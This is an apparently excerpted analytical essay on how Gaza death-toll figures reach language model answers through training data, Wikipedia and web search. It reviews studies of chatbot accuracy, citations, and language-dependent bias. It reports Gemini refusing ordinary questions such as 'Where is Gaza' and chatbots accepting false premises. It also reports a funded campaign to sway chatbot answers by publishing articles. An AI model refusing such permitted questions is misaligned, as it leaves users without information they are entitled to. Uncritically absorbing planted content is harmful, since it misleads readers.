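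The separate table shows how much the estimate of civilian deaths depends on the percentage used. Action on Armed Violence's three calculations from October 2024 put the civilian share at 74.0%, 80.6% and 84.4%. Applied to 74,370 deaths, the lowest gives about 55,000 civilians and the highest about 62,800. The 83% that newspapers derived from the leaked Israeli database would give about 61,700. Israel's claim of 25,000 dead fighters would leave 49,370 civilians, if all those fighters were in the ministry's count.

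Readers would learn more from "roughly 80%, on estimates from 2024" than from 59,496. The separate table already comes close to this. Most rows have a source, a date, the total the estimate started from and a short explanation, so readers can see why Netanyahu's figures come to 53% civilians while the Euro-Mediterranean Human Rights Monitor, an advocacy group, arrived at about 90%. According to the note on Netanyahu's figures, he provided no evidence for them. The table is the article's best example of giving several figures, because readers can judge the numbers as well as compare them.

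### Estimates out of order

The lead handles the independent estimates less well. It gives 64,260 direct deaths by June 2024, a probable toll above 70,000 by October 2024, and 93,000 by May 2025. It then gives the survey's 75,200 by 5 January 2025 and the Max Planck team's 78,318 by 31 December 2024. A reader who overlooks the dates will think that the estimates fell by about 18,000, or that the researchers disagree far more than they do.

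In order of their end dates, most of the apparent disagreement disappears:

| End date | Estimate of direct deaths |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | 64,260 |
| October 2024 | More than 70,000 |
| 31 December 2024 | 78,318 |
| 5 January 2025 | 75,200 |
| May 2025 | 93,000 (77,000–109,000) |
| 6 October 2025 | 100,000–126,000 |

Only the two estimates from around the turn of the year don't fit the pattern, and the discrepancy of about 3,000 deaths is well within both of their intervals. The lead gives the last range as the toll "by November 2025", but that is when the Max Planck team published it. The analysis ended on 6 October, so the table uses that date instead. The lead also omits the team's newer version, which raised the estimate for the same date to more than 115,000.

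Even after sorting, all the rows except the survey depend on the capture–recapture study. The estimates for October 2024 and May 2025 extend its result, and the Max Planck model takes its reporting rates from it. An editor who gave the survey's estimate beside the ministry's count for the same date, and described the others as extrapolations, would use fewer numbers and show readers more clearly how strong the evidence is.

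## How a figure gets from Wikipedia into a model's answer

An editor who corrects a death toll on Wikipedia changes the article for every reader at once. A language model that answers from memory doesn't have the correction until its developer trains a new version, and even then the correction competes with older copies of the article and thousands of news reports. A model that searches the web can give the corrected figure the same day if it finds the article and uses the right sentence.

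### Wikipedia's place in the training text

To train a model on Wikipedia, developers usually download a complete copy of the site from a particular date, strip out the formatting and add the text to a much larger collection. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, has published the training mix of its model Olmo 3. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied 2.51 billion of the main mix's 5.93 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.04%. The Wikipedia copy dated from March 2023, seven months before the war began, so it contained nothing about the war's death toll.

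Olmo 3 must therefore have learned about deaths in Gaza mostly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The archive made up 76.1% of the mix and ran to 31 December 2024, when the ministry's count stood at 45,541. An answer from memory would be at least 28,800 below the ministry's total of 74,370 for October 2026. The model could have learned about the 2024 *Lancet* letter that projected four indirect deaths for every direct one, but not about the household survey that contradicted it, which came out after 2024.

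Web crawls also contain Wikipedia text, because other sites copy its articles. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found Wikipedia passages in RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages that excludes Wikipedia's own site. The figure of 0.04% therefore probably understates how much Wikipedia text Olmo 3 learned from.

Cleaning the text can remove numbers. Olmo 3's developers ran their copy of Wikipedia through a program that strips out markup, which includes the code for tables and summary boxes. A death toll that appears only in a table may be lost, while one in the opening paragraph should remain.

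How much a model learns from a text also depends on how often the text appears in its training data. Olmo 3's developers scored web pages for quality, dropped the worst and repeated the best up to seven times. They also chose a mix of topics that gave good results on their tests, which greatly increased the share of science and software pages. News about the war probably makes up a smaller share of the training data than of the web.

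They did not repeat Wikipedia in the main mix and used only about two-thirds of the text they had. They thought a small but valuable source has little effect at that stage and is more useful in *midtraining*, a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens of better text. They added 3 billion tokens of machine-written questions and answers to that stage, called "Wiki To RCQA", which appear to be reading exercises based on Wikipedia. That is more text than Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supplied to the main mix.

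The chipmaker NVIDIA also gives good sources more weight late in training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a second phase that uses mainly high-quality text and gives Wikipedia as the example. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which covers a larger model in the same family, reports that the switch came after about 15 trillion tokens, three-quarters of the way through the first round of training. Web pages and text generated from them are still the largest part of the training data after the switch, at about 38%.

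### Old copies of the same article

Cheng and colleagues tested whether a model's knowledge of Wikipedia extends to the date of the copy its developers used. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most heavily edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well different models predicted the opening of each version. A model predicts text better if its training data contained that text or something very similar, so the month with the best predictions indicates which version it learned. Cheng and colleagues call this month the *effective cutoff*.

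Models trained on the Pile, a collection from 2020, had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy that the Pile included three times. The RedPajama models were trained on a copy from March 2023 but best matched Wikipedia versions from mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in their training data came from versions older than 2023. Web crawls had brought in many old copies, and the duplicate filters missed those that differed slightly, for example in spacing or citation numbers.

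These models are now several years old, and some developers handle duplicates differently. Olmo 3's developers kept the most recently crawled page from each group of nearly identical pages, which should favour newer totals. But they compared pages only within each of 32 batches, so an old copy in one batch could remain alongside a newer one in another. The filter may also fail to match old and new versions of an article that changed as much as the one on the war's casualties.

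*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates after which the answers suddenly got worse. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, that date was September 2023, ten months before the declared cutoff of July 2024. A user relying on the declared cutoff would expect the model to have learned a total of about 39,000 deaths, but by the measured date, its reliable knowledge ends before the war. The model has probably still learned something about the war, since it got some later questions right and few events in the test are likely to have had as much coverage.

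A model's score can also drop because it declines to answer more questions. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, scored an average of 1.25 out of 2 on events up to February 2023 and 0.93 on events between then and December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its developer may have trained it on less text about the later period. But the share of questions it declined to answer also rose, from 28.7% to 46.8%. If each refusal scored zero, its average on the questions it answered was 1.75 in both periods, so refusals alone could explain the drop.

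### Why a running total is hard to learn

The ministry has updated its total almost daily for much of the war, so training text that ends in May 2025 contains hundreds of different values, each current for only a few days. Training teaches a model to predict the next words from the words before them. After a phrase such as "the number of people killed in Gaza has passed", the training text continues with 10,000, 30,000 or 50,000, depending on its date.

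Older numbers probably appear more often, because writers have had more time to repeat them. Round numbers also get repeated because they make headlines and later articles keep referring to them. In March 2024, for example, Wikipedia's main article on the war gave the toll as more than 30,000. A website that copied the article then and never updated its copy would still show that number, and a crawler could save the page years later.

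A model can also learn that the totals rise and which date each one belongs to, but it may not use this knowledge unless the question mentions a date. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, studied 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as one chief executive replacing another. They first checked that a model could produce the newer name when the question included a date. When the question had no date, the model favoured the older name in 4–10% of the cases that passed this check, depending on the model. Adding a phrase such as "As of 2024" restored the newer name in 61–81% of those cases.

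The experiment used four small models without chat training, and each question had only two competing answers. A question about a death toll has hundreds, so including a date may help less. A date also cannot help a model recall a number it never learned. Adding "as of October 2026" would not help a model whose training text ends in May 2025, and might lead it to attach the new date to an old total.

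The ministry's count in October 2026 was 74,370. The table shows how far below that a model's answer would be if it gave the last total in its training text.

| Training text ends | Ministry's count at the time | Shortfall in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | About 30,000 | About 44,400 (60%) |
| May 2025 | About 53,000 | About 21,400 (29%) |
| August 2025 | 62,122 | 12,248 (16%) |
| June 2026 | 73,001 | 1,369 (2%) |

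These are best cases, because a model trained on text up to May 2025 could still answer 40,000 or 30,000 if those numbers were more common in that text.

The shortfall grows unevenly. The ministry's count rose by about 9,000 in the three months from May to August 2025, but by only 1,369 in the four months from June to October 2026. For a model with text up to June 2026, the few missing months therefore matter much less than the kind of figure it gives. The household survey's estimate of violent deaths was 26,110 higher than the ministry's count for the same period, a gap 19 times as large as the shortfall since June.

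Chatbots can stay in use long after their training text ends. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026, and none had a training cutoff later than January 2025. Without searching, even those with the newest training text would have been roughly 25,000 short of the ministry's count of deaths, which had reached 71,667 by late January 2026. GPT-4o mini had a cutoff of 1 October 2023, six days before the war began.

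### Training in tone and caution

After a model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further on example answers and on ratings of its own answers. This stage probably teaches it few new facts about Gaza, but it can affect whether the model names the ministry as the source, dates the total, warns that the total has probably risen since, or declines to give a figure.

Pęzik and colleagues found that models differed widely in how often they declined to answer questions about events after their last measured cutoff. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the time, GPT-OSS-120B 32% and the small Gemma 3 4B 13%. The prompt told every model to write "I don't know" if it did not know, so refusals may be rarer in ordinary use. A model like GPT-4o would probably decline to give a toll from after its cutoff, while a model like Gemma 3 4B would probably give an old or invented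 number.

Companies also give a chatbot standing instructions, called a *system prompt*, with every question. Suzgun and colleagues compared the two that companies had published. xAI told its chatbot Grok that it had "no strict knowledge cutoff". Anthropic gave Claude a cutoff date and told it to say that its answer might be out of date and to suggest a web search. Claude's instructions should make it hedge more when it answers from memory about deaths in Gaza, but Suzgun and colleagues do not claim that the prompts explain the differences in accuracy they found.

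Claude's system prompt gave the date August 2025, but the version tested had a documented training cutoff of January 2025. A model that relied on the prompt's date could give about 46,000 as the total for August 2025, when the ministry's count was 62,122.

### From the question to a passage

Companies don't publish the details of their search systems, but an answer based on search generally takes four steps:

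1. The model rewrites the question as one or more search queries.
2. A search engine finds pages and ranks them.
3. The system selects passages from the highest-ranked pages.
4. The model writes an answer from those passages and adds links.

Rewriting a question as a search query can change what it is about. "How many people have died in Gaza?" might become "Gaza death toll October 2026", which favours recent news, or "Gaza war casualties", which favours Wikipedia's article on that subject. A query with "killed" instead of "died" is less likely to find anything about deaths from hunger or disease.

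Search ranking determines which sources can appear in the answer. If the top results are all news reports of the ministry's latest total, the model will have a recent number but may not get an independent estimate. If Wikipedia's article comes first, the model may get both a total and an independent estimate, but the total will only be as recent as its last update. In late November 2026, Wikipedia's total was seven weeks old.

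A long article may not fit into the space that a system allows for each source, so the choice of passage matters as well. English Wikipedia's article on the war's casualties contains at least three passages that could each supply a "Gaza" total:

| Passage | Total a model might give for Gaza | What the answer would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence | 77,632 | The number also covers Israelis and Palestinians in the West Bank |
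| The table's figure for Gaza | 74,370 | This is the ministry's count, which leaves out most indirect deaths |
| Sentence on the household survey | 75,200 | This is an estimate of violent deaths up to 5 January 2025, with an interval of 63,600–86,800 |

In the first case, a model could copy the number exactly and still be wrong. The other two numbers differ by only 830, but they cover different periods. The survey's period ended 21 months earlier, and the ministry's count for that period, including deaths it added later, was only 49,090. A model that received both passages might wrongly report that independent researchers had confirmed the ministry's later count.

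Details can also disappear while the model writes. Shortening "at least 74,370 as of 9 October, according to the Gaza Health Ministry" to "about 74,000 people" removes the source, the date and the fact that the number is a minimum. Even if the answer links to the article, the reader may not follow the link. The model can also leave out an interval, or never receive it because the passage the system retrieved ends before the sentence that gives it.

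### How well chatbots answer from the news

Suzgun and colleagues tested the whole process, from the query to the finished answer. Each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they used a language model to write 25 multiple-choice questions from the latest reports of each of six BBC News services. Six chatbots answered all 2,100 questions with their own web search switched on, and 88.1% of the 12,600 answers were correct.

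| BBC service | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| US & Canada (English) | 91.3% |
| Turkish | 90.0% |
| Russian | 89.9% |
| Arabic | 89.2% |
| Afrique (French) | 88.9% |
| Hindi | 79.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate overall, at 95.6%, and GPT-4o mini the least, at 69.0%. On the US and Canadian questions, turning off web search lowered accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points, so roughly a third to just under half of the chatbots' correct answers depended on the pages they found. Without search, they still got 51–61% right, perhaps partly by guessing among the five options.

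Multiple choice inflates these scores. When the researchers repeated one day's questions without the options, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 70%. In one example from the paper, the options made up for a poor calculation. GPT-5 had to find the rate of gun licences in British Columbia, and divided 357,053 licences from 2023 by a population of 5,130,251 from 2019. It reported 6.05 licences per 100 people, although the division gives 6.96. It then picked the nearest option, 6,240 per 100,000, which was marked correct. A user who asks for a death toll usually gives no options, so a mistake like that would appear in the answer.

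A question about Gaza's total is in some ways easier than the test questions, which asked about details from single articles. Thousands of pages report the ministry's total, and a chatbot needs only one recent page. But many other pages have old totals or count something else, so a wrong number is also easy to find.

### How a number loses its meaning

Suzgun and colleagues also sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had failed to find relevant or sufficient material. In another 32.7%, it had found a source on the right topic with different details. For instance, BBC Hindi reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but a chatbot answered from an English page that gave 10–12%. A model that takes 77,632 from Wikipedia's opening sentence as the toll for Gaza would make the same kind of mistake.

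The other causes were much rarer, but several could affect how a chatbot reports a death toll. In 4.5% of the wrong answers, the chatbot credited a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place. Crediting the Government Media Office's numbers to the ministry would be an error of this kind. Confused dates accounted for 1.8%, although the researchers think this is too low because many such errors also fit the category of different details. Lost or misapplied qualifiers accounted for 1.5%, but the questions rarely tested whether an answer kept them, so a chatbot could drop "at least" and still choose the correct option. The smaller percentages are rough because three language models sorted the errors and agreed unanimously in only 54.5% of cases.

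A mistake in the question can do more damage than one in a source. The researchers changed one detail in some of the US and Canadian questions to make the premise false, then gave them to four of the chatbots. Accuracy fell from 88–96% to between 19% and 70%, and GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Someone who misread Wikipedia's opening sentence might ask, "How many of the 77,632 people killed in Gaza were children?" A chatbot that accepted the premise would probably apply a percentage for Gaza to a total that covers more than Gaza.

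### How often chatbots cite Wikipedia

English Wikipedia was the most-cited website in the study, even though five of the six BBC services do not publish in English. It also ranked first for the Hindi questions, with 3.1% of citations, ahead of the *Hindustan Times* (2.5%), the Hindi-language outlet Aaj Tak (2.2%) and *India Today* (2.1%). In the paper, Suzgun and colleagues place English Wikipedia among the top three in five of the six regions. *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a Stanford HAI summary by two of them, places it among the top three in all six.

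English Wikipedia ranked first on the Hindi questions with only 3.1% of the citations. The chatbots gave about 329 citations a day across 150 Hindi answers, so about ten citations a day went to English Wikipedia, and at most about 7% of the answers cited it. It came first mainly because the other citations were spread over a great many websites.

These numbers are also an uncertain guide to how much Wikipedia influences chatbots. The researchers could not trace some of the Gemini models' citations, because the links did not show which page they led to. They asked every question from servers in the United States, which may have brought up more English pages. The test also used breaking news. Wikipedia has a long article on deaths in the Gaza war, so chatbots may cite it more often on that subject than on a minor story from the same day.

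Some news sites restrict automated access, which makes models rely more on Wikipedia. The BBC has threatened AI companies with legal action for copying its articles without permission. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude in none. Suzgun and colleagues attribute the gap at least as much to how the companies treat such restrictions as to the quality of their search.

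Anyone may reuse Wikipedia's text under an open licence, so an AI company does not need a private agreement to train on it. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, sells large users faster and more convenient access through Wikimedia Enterprise, and Google has been a customer since 2022. An edited casualty figure could reach a search system through such a feed within minutes. The feed would not help the system pick the right passage, and it would not update a model that had already finished training.

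### Competition from news agencies

A model can also get the ministry's totals by either route from reports by news agencies such as the Associated Press. If an answer gives 73,001 and names the ministry, the number alone would not show whether it came from Wikipedia or a news report, partly because Wikipedia's editors take the totals from the same reports.

In training data, the agencies have the advantage of volume. They publish a report with a new total every few days, and many websites reprint it, while Wikipedia has one main article and updates the number in it. In Olmo 3's main mix, web pages outweigh the separate Wikipedia copy by about 1,800 to one. Its developers tried to remove copies that differed only in their headers or footers, so a hundred reprints of one report might shrink to a few. But reports from different days would remain, each with its own total. Removing reprints therefore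 reduces the agencies' advantage but doesn't make the latest total more common than older ones.

When a model searches the web, the agency reports it finds are usually newer than Wikipedia's article and have the date at the top. A report can also contain more than one death toll. In their Associated Press report of 14 June 2026, Shurafa and Magdy gave nearly 1,000 deaths since the ceasefire a paragraph before the total of 73,001. A system that selected only the earlier paragraph could answer that nearly 1,000 people had been killed in Gaza, and correctly link to a reliable source. The sentence with the total credits the ministry, but the next paragraph describes the ministry and its records, so a short excerpt could include the attribution without that description.

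Reprints also make citations hard to interpret. Netscape's news page carries the same report, and a chatbot that found it there might cite Netscape. A count of citations by website would then omit both the agency that wrote the report and the ministry that supplied the number. If the chatbot instead cited a Wikipedia article whose editors had taken their total from that report, the citation would be counted under Wikipedia, even though the number came from the same agency and ministry.

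## What models have been found to answer, and how far Wikipedia explains it

Researchers asked ChatGPT about deaths in Gaza before the present war began. Their most thorough experiment covered individual airstrikes and used GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Later tests used newer chatbots but mostly examined their tone, sources or refusals, and seldom the death tolls they gave.

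### Airstrike tolls in Hebrew and Arabic

In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) tested whether ChatGPT gave lower death tolls when asked in the attacker's language. They are a political scientist and a physicist with no evident stake in either conflict. They randomly selected 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from a dataset of violent events that the Uppsala Conflict Data Program compiles mainly from international news reports. For example, they asked how many people had died in the Israeli airstrike on the Nuseirat refugee camp on 21 August 2014. They put each question about Israeli airstrikes to ChatGPT 50 times in Hebrew and 50 times in Arabic because its answers varied from one run to the next.

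On average, the Arabic tolls were higher than the Hebrew ones by 34% of the mean of the two, with a standard error of 11 points. Steinert and Kazenwadel divided each difference by that mean, so their percentages differ from ordinary percentage increases. If the model gave 14 deaths in Arabic and 10 in Hebrew, for example, the difference would be 4 ÷ 12, or 33%, although the Arabic toll would be 40% higher than the Hebrew one.

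The paper's abstract reports tolls 34% lower in Hebrew, while the University of Zurich's press release, *User Language Distorts ChatGPT Information on Armed Conflicts*, puts them 34% higher in Arabic. Neither is quite right. The preprint, Kazenwadel and Steinert's *How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT* (2023), pooled both conflicts and found tolls 27% lower in the attacker's language. It came out in July 2023, so the experiment can't have covered the present war.

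The model denied that an airstrike had happened or described a different event 50 times in Hebrew and seven times in Arabic. The average difference of 34% excludes these answers, and counting them as zero deaths would raise it to more than 50%.

The wording also differed. When asked only what had happened in an airstrike, the model mentioned civilian deaths more than twice as often in Arabic as in Hebrew, and the deaths of children six times as often. It used "terrorist" more than six times as often in Hebrew as in Arabic. "Hamas" was the fourth most common word in Hebrew but was not among the top 15 in Arabic. These counts don't show whether the model ever linked a health ministry to Hamas.

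Steinert and Kazenwadel repeated the test with GPT-4 on ten airstrikes from each conflict. GPT-4 again gave higher tolls in Arabic than in Hebrew, though it gave exact numbers less often.

Steinert and Kazenwadel also looked up Arabic news reports from the day of each airstrike and the three days after it. The tolls in these reports matched those in the Uppsala dataset, but the model's were significantly higher in both Hebrew and Arabic. The researchers think the model confused small attacks with deadlier, better-known ones, or gave cumulative totals. So for these airstrikes, its Hebrew tolls were probably closer to the truth than its higher Arabic ones.

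The researchers could not establish why the languages differed. Their news database had no Hebrew sources, so they could not check whether the Hebrew press reported lower tolls or covered fewer of the airstrikes. They also did not compare the Hebrew and Arabic Wikipedias. They did find evidence against the explanation that the model had less text in one language. Hebrew has far fewer speakers than Arabic, and Turkish has far more than Kurdish, yet the tolls were lower in the attacker's language in both conflicts.

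*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the effect of language was not limited to GPT-3.5. In all three models it tested, the balance between Russia-leaning and Ukraine-leaning answers depended on the language. However, those models were agreeing or disagreeing with statements, which is a different task from giving a death toll.

### When Gemini would not answer

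In early 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini often declined questions related to the conflict. Zeff and Germain asked five chatbots 20 controversial questions for *We Tested AI Censorship*, an article on the technology news site Gizmodo. Gemini declined ten, including "Where is Gaza", for which it suggested a Google search. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI each declined three, and Grok declined none. All four said where Gaza is. The journalists asked each question once and did not present the test as conclusive.

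Attia (2026), in *Algorithmic Framing of Conflict*, used a better design to find out what triggered the refusals. Between May and July 2024, she gave Gemini and ChatGPT pairs of prompts on subjects such as children's welfare and media coverage. One prompt in each pair used words like "Israel" and "Palestine", and the other left them out. Gemini refused more often when the prompt identified the conflict.

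Attia, who teaches media at an Egyptian academy, set out to study discrimination against Arabs, but she does not treat a refusal as proof of political motive, since a keyword filter could also cause one. Her results are rough because she ran each prompt only once per chatbot. The published article also still contains an instruction to specify the version of ChatGPT.

These refusals have since stopped, but they complicate any account of Wikipedia's influence. If a filter stopped Gemini from answering, what Wikipedia or the newspapers had written about the toll did not affect its response.

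### Tests of tone, language and accuracy

In *The Bias in the Machine*, a conference paper from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, Ram compared three major chatbots using Hebrew prompts in Israel, Arabic prompts in Lebanon and Israel, and English prompts in the United Kingdom. The chatbots differed in how they presented facts, whom they held responsible and which sources they chose. Hebrew and English were each tested in only one place, so it is hard to separate the effect of language from that of location.

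Ram also found that the chatbots relied heavily on official state institutions, even when these circulated contested or misleading claims. When asked about deaths, a chatbot could rely on the Gaza Health Ministry or the Israeli army, and its answer would be very different depending on which it used. Her abstract does not name the chatbots or give any death tolls.

King, Abbas and Jegić (2026), in *The political economy of AI*, tested ChatGPT in English and Arabic and found anti-Palestinian bias in both. Their examples include answers that left out Palestinians' refugee status and right of return. They write as committed critics of Israel and call the war a genocide. If they are right about the Arabic answers, a model's answers do not simply favour whoever speaks the language of the question.

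The ADL came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Jewish Insider's *Leading AI tools demonstrate ‘concerning’ bias against Israel and Jews* (2025) reported that the ADL had GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama each evaluate statements, some of them about the Israel–Hamas war, 8,600 times. The ADL said all four models showed "concerning patterns" of bias against Jews and Israel. Both studies could have measured correctly and still disagree, because King and colleagues looked at text that ChatGPT wrote, while the ADL asked models to judge text the ADL had written.

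Answers can also depend on who is asking. In the ADL's test, they changed with the name the user gave. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) scored how similar a model's answers were when people from different demographic groups asked about the same topic. Scores for the Israeli–Palestinian conflict ranged from 0.488 to 0.918 across models, the widest spread of any topic. The lowest score is partly due to empty or invalid answers. The scores measure only whether answers agree, so a model that gave everyone the same outdated death toll would also score high.

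In another test, the ADL found that chatbots gave vaguer answers in Persian than in English to questions about antisemitism and the war with Iran. Nobody appears to have checked whether the same happens with death tolls. If it does, a Persian speaker might get "tens of thousands" where an English speaker gets a number and a date.

The largest check of chatbots' accuracy on the news came from 22 public broadcasters, which have an interest in showing that chatbots handle their reporting badly. DW, the German international broadcaster and one of the 22, reported that 45% of answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity had at least one significant issue. Serious sourcing problems appeared in 31% of answers and major factual errors in 20%. These percentages are for news in general and could be quite different for questions about Gaza.

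### The test that asked for casualty figures

Between 1 October and 12 November 2025, researchers at FDD, the think tank that wanted the media to be more wary of the ministry, asked ChatGPT 5.0, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 for casualty figures from the war. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (Siskind, 2026) describes the test, which also covered Ukraine and Taiwan. It used about 180 English questions, each ending with "Cite your sources."

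They asked most questions in a neutral form and in two slanted ones. For casualties in Gaza, these were:

- **Neutral:** "What are the latest casualty figures in the Israel-Gaza war?"
- **Slanted towards Palestinians:** "What are the latest Palestinian casualty figures from Israeli airstrikes in Gaza?"
- **Slanted towards Israel:** "How many Hamas fighters have been killed in recent Israeli operations?"

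Siskind treats these as versions of one question, but each has a different number as its answer. The neutral version covers both sides and could include the injured. The second is limited to airstrikes, which the ministry's total does not separate from other attacks. For the third, a chatbot would have to use Israeli claims or outside estimates. If the chatbots cited different sources for the three, the reason could be the different numbers requested, the slant of the wording, or both.

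The memo reports which websites the chatbots cited, but not whether any of them gave the ministry's count (67,160 on 6 October 2025), an older one or an independent estimate. It also doesn't report whether the answers named the ministry, called it Hamas-run, dated the toll or gave a range. No other known test has measured how often chatbots do these things.

Wikipedia was the most-cited website, with 556 citations, and appeared for 80% of questions. Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster, had 228 citations and appeared for 52%. These percentages probably count a question if any of the three chatbots cited the site. The memo lists 171 questions, so the three chatbots gave 513 answers. If Al Jazeera had appeared in 52% of those answers, it would have had at least 267 citations, not 228. Any one chatbot may therefore have cited Wikipedia for well under 80% of the questions.

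Even so, Wikipedia was far more prominent than in the test by Suzgun and colleagues, where at most about 7% of the answers to Hindi questions cited its English edition. Their questions came from that day's BBC reports, while FDD's included many that suit an encyclopedia, such as what the two-state solution is or what happened on 7 October 2023. The rate at which chatbots cite Wikipedia for the death toll itself could be anywhere between the two.

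Siskind acknowledges that OpenAI updated ChatGPT during the test, that Claude began in October to cite "general knowledge" for some answers, and that the ceasefire began ten days into the test. The chatbots also cited different sources when the researchers sent questions through the *API*, the interface that programmers use. On the neutral Gaza questions, they cited Al Jazeera for 70% in the ordinary chat window but 45% through the API, and the Turkish state agency Anadolu 14 times in the chat window but twice through the API. Wikipedia came first in both. Steinert and Kazenwadel sent all their questions through the API, so the death tolls they collected may also differ from what ordinary users saw.

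The memo's main finding is that "state-aligned propaganda" appeared in 57% of answers. FDD's experts chose which outlets to put in that category, and they included WAFA, the Palestinian Authority's news agency. A chatbot that correctly took the ministry's latest total from WAFA would therefore have counted as citing propaganda. Because the finding is based on who owns the sources, it is weak evidence of whether the answers were accurate.

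### Who says that Wikipedia shapes the answers

The ADL says that biased Wikipedia pages reach millions of people through AI training and search. Siskind is also concerned about Wikipedia's dominance in citations. She cites an ADL investigation that identified at least 30 editors working together on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and Larry Sanger, a founder of Wikipedia, who has called it "captured by anonymous editors". She gives an August 2025 letter from the US House oversight committee to the Wikimedia Foundation as an example of concern in Congress about distorted coverage of Gaza and Ukraine.

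Other critics blame Al Jazeera for the same problem. *'Reliable' Al Jazeera Is Top Source for OpenAI and Google-Powered AI News*, published by the conservative American news site the Washington Free Beacon, reported that ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok all listed the broadcaster among their most reliable sources on the conflict. Senator Tom Cotton told the site that American AI companies should not rely on Al Jazeera for anything.

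The Free Beacon asked the chatbots which sources they used, and ChatGPT gave a breakdown for the past month. A chatbot normally has no record of its conversations with other people, but it can still write a plausible list. FDD's count of actual citations is much better evidence.

None of these critics has traced a death toll from Wikipedia to a model's answer. Wikipedia's editors would decide what users of models read about the ministry only if Wikipedia left out "Hamas-run", models took the figure and its wording from Wikipedia instead of the news, and models kept that wording in their answers.

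### Does Wikipedia leave out the qualifier?

Since the September 2024 ruling, the English Wikipedia has mostly left out the phrase. But a model may also have learned from older articles, which sometimes used it, or from other language editions.

It would also be an exaggeration to say that the editors decide the toll, because they copy the number and choose only the words around it and the estimates beside it. If a chatbot gives 74,370 deaths because Wikipedia does, the editors have helped to pass on the ministry's count.

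### Do models take the toll from Wikipedia?

FDD's count of citations is the best evidence that they do. Siskind also cites a survey by BuzzStream, a public relations firm, in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from fetching their articles. This probably leaves chatbots more dependent on Wikipedia.

However, a link in an answer does not prove that the number came from the linked page. When FDD asked which parts of Gaza the Israeli army controlled, ChatGPT replied that it controlled more than 50% of the territory and linked to two pages whose headlines gave 70% and 81%. Siskind presents this as a factual conflict, but the headline figures also included no-go zones and areas under displacement orders, so they may have measured something else. Either way, the 50% did not come from those headlines. A chatbot could likewise link to Wikipedia's casualties article while giving a toll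 it had learned from years of news reports.

Models could also have learned from news reports whether to use the qualifier "Hamas-run". *Media Coverage of War Victims* (2025) counted phrases that cast doubt on casualty figures in the reporting of outlets including the BBC and CNN. It found "Hamas-run Gaza Health Ministry" four times in one outlet's sentences about casualties and not at all in another's. The study assumes that the phrase casts doubt, but Wikipedia's editors were arguing about whether it does.

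Governments may also be trying to influence the answers. OECD's *Israel Funds AI Chatbot Manipulation Campaign to Influence Gaza War Narratives* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a $46.5 million contract between the Israeli government and Clock Tower X, a firm owned by the American political consultant Brad Parscale. The firm reportedly published hundreds of pro-Israel articles on several websites to change how chatbots answer questions about the war. If the account is right, this was a paid attempt to influence models without going through Wikipedia. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, so the details need checking, and the contract is not evidence that any answers changed.

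### Does the wording survive?

Nobody has measured this for the ministry, and the multiple-choice questions that Suzgun and colleagues used rarely checked for lost qualifiers.

A missing phrase is especially hard to trace to a source. If an answer credits 74,370 deaths to the "Gaza Health Ministry", the model may have followed Wikipedia. It may equally have followed a news report with the same wording, or dropped "Hamas-run" while shortening a report that used it. An answer that says "Hamas-run" is a little more informative, because those words are unlikely to have come from the current English Wikipedia.

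The Algemeiner's *How You Can Help Train Major AI Platforms to Tell the Truth*, which urges readers to challenge chatbots about Israel, includes a conversation in which a user asks ChatGPT about accusations of genocide. ChatGPT first stresses the credibility of those making them, such as the United Nations. The user then asks whether much of the information comes from the ministry, whether Hamas controls the ministry and whether Hamas is a designated terrorist organisation, and ChatGPT agrees each time.

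The model could therefore state the ministry's link to Hamas when the user brought it up. If it had not mentioned the link earlier, that was not because Wikipedia or anyone else had kept it out of the training text. The company's later training or the wording of the first question could explain the difference just as well.

### Too trusting or too doubtful?

The Algemeiner complains that chatbots present the United Nations as an independent authority when its figures come from the ministry. This is correct for the death toll. For example, "the ministry and the UN both report 74,370 deaths" makes one count look like two. The Free Beacon quotes a similar mistake by Grok, which defended Al Jazeera by calling its casualty figures trustworthy partly because the UN cross-references them.

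But the user's three questions do not show that the count is wrong. Since the independent estimates are higher than the ministry's total, a chatbot that relies on that total is more likely to understate the number of deaths than to overstate it. The complaint is stronger for the first toll reported after a single attack, such as the explosion at al-Ahli hospital.

Critics on the other side say that chatbots, like much of the Western press, treat Palestinian suffering with undue suspicion. King and colleagues found omissions in ChatGPT's answers, and *Media Coverage of War Victims* found that Western news cast doubt on Palestinian casualty counts more than on Israeli ones. Models that learned from this news could do the same. If a chatbot attached "Hamas-run" to every Palestinian figure but gave Israeli figures without comment, it would encourage readers to distrust only the Palestinian figures.

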